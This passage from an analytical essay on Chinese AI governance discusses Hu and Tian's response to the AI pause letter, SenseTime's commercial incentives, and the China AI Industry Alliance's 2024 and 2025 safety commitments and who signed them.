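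Hu and Tian neither endorse the pause nor reject it outright. They reply that AI had seen two broadly healthy races over the previous decade, one in technology and one in governance, and that progress in technology had sped up governance. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the EU produced a draft report on robots and civil law in May, five American companies published AI principles in September, and the White House issued a report in October. Hu and Tian ask everyone to keep a "dynamic balance" and avoid a "runaway race" in either technology or regulation.

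The example is weaker than it looks because all three responses were reports or voluntary principles. The EU's AI Act did not come into force until eight years after AlphaGo's victory, so governance was far behind the technology.

Hu and Tian then make four proposals. Governments should first deal with risks that have already appeared, by setting clear minimum rules on privacy, intellectual property, competition and basic model safety. Companies and researchers should invest in safety tools. Regulators should cooperate across borders and help poorer countries build expertise. The last proposal is to educate the public, including through more "guidance and supervision" of the media and public opinion to prevent misinformation. In China that language also describes state control of the press, so this is another proposal that would be hard to transfer from one political system to another.

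Starting with present harms is reasonable because regulators can investigate a leak or a fraud, write a rule against it and check whether companies comply. Rules for dangers nobody has seen may target the wrong problems, and they can favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. SenseTime, which had launched SenseNova less than three weeks after the open letter, also had a commercial reason to prefer this approach.

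But the pause letter was mainly about systems that did not exist yet, and a policy for observed risks does not address them. Such a policy also fits poorly with Hu and Tian's own account of AI 2.0. If one model's faults can spread to thousands of products, waiting for visible harm gives them time to spread, and the best time to check for them is before release. Elsewhere, Hu and Tian mention a call by the Center for AI Safety to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, but they do not discuss whether it is right.

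### The Chinese safety commitments

Chinese industry later adopted a common position on some of the same issues in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Companies promised to set up safety teams, have specialists attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits, and support research on the risks of the most advanced systems. "Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology" is among the first 17 signatories.

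Much of this resembles SenseTrust, including the promise to detect poisoned data. The commitment to openness goes a little further than SenseTime did in 2023, but a company could keep it without publishing any test scores. In *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI points out that the commitments are voluntary. It also found that they put less weight on defining critical risk thresholds than the international commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

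An updated version followed on 26 July 2025, at a WAIC session on development and safety hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions. The lead author was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and extends the sixth from researching frontier safety to preventing risks in frontier fields. Companies are to pay more attention to the possible abuse of AI in high-risk situations.

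This goes modestly beyond the white paper's emphasis on harms already observed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the new text does not define frontier risks and drops the earlier references to AI agents and robots. However, at the same session, the academy's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology.

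SenseTime signed the 2024 commitments, but it is less clear whether it separately signed the 2025 version. Neither the academy nor the news site IT Home (2025) listed signatories with the new text. Concordia AI reported that the website for the commitments showed five new companies joining the original 17, which would include SenseTime. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, describe a second round that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, did not join. A reader commented on their article that the new version was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The safest reading is that SenseTime remained a signatory of the original, and no separate signature on the update has been found.

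Official language has since moved further from the white paper's priorities. At WAIC 2026, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" of AI, his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. DigiChina cautions that he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Before that speech, in its December 2025 brochure, SenseTime listed its own governance challenges: opaque models, large-scale misuse, conflicts between general and professional values, data security, and outdated tests. The list did not include loss of control.
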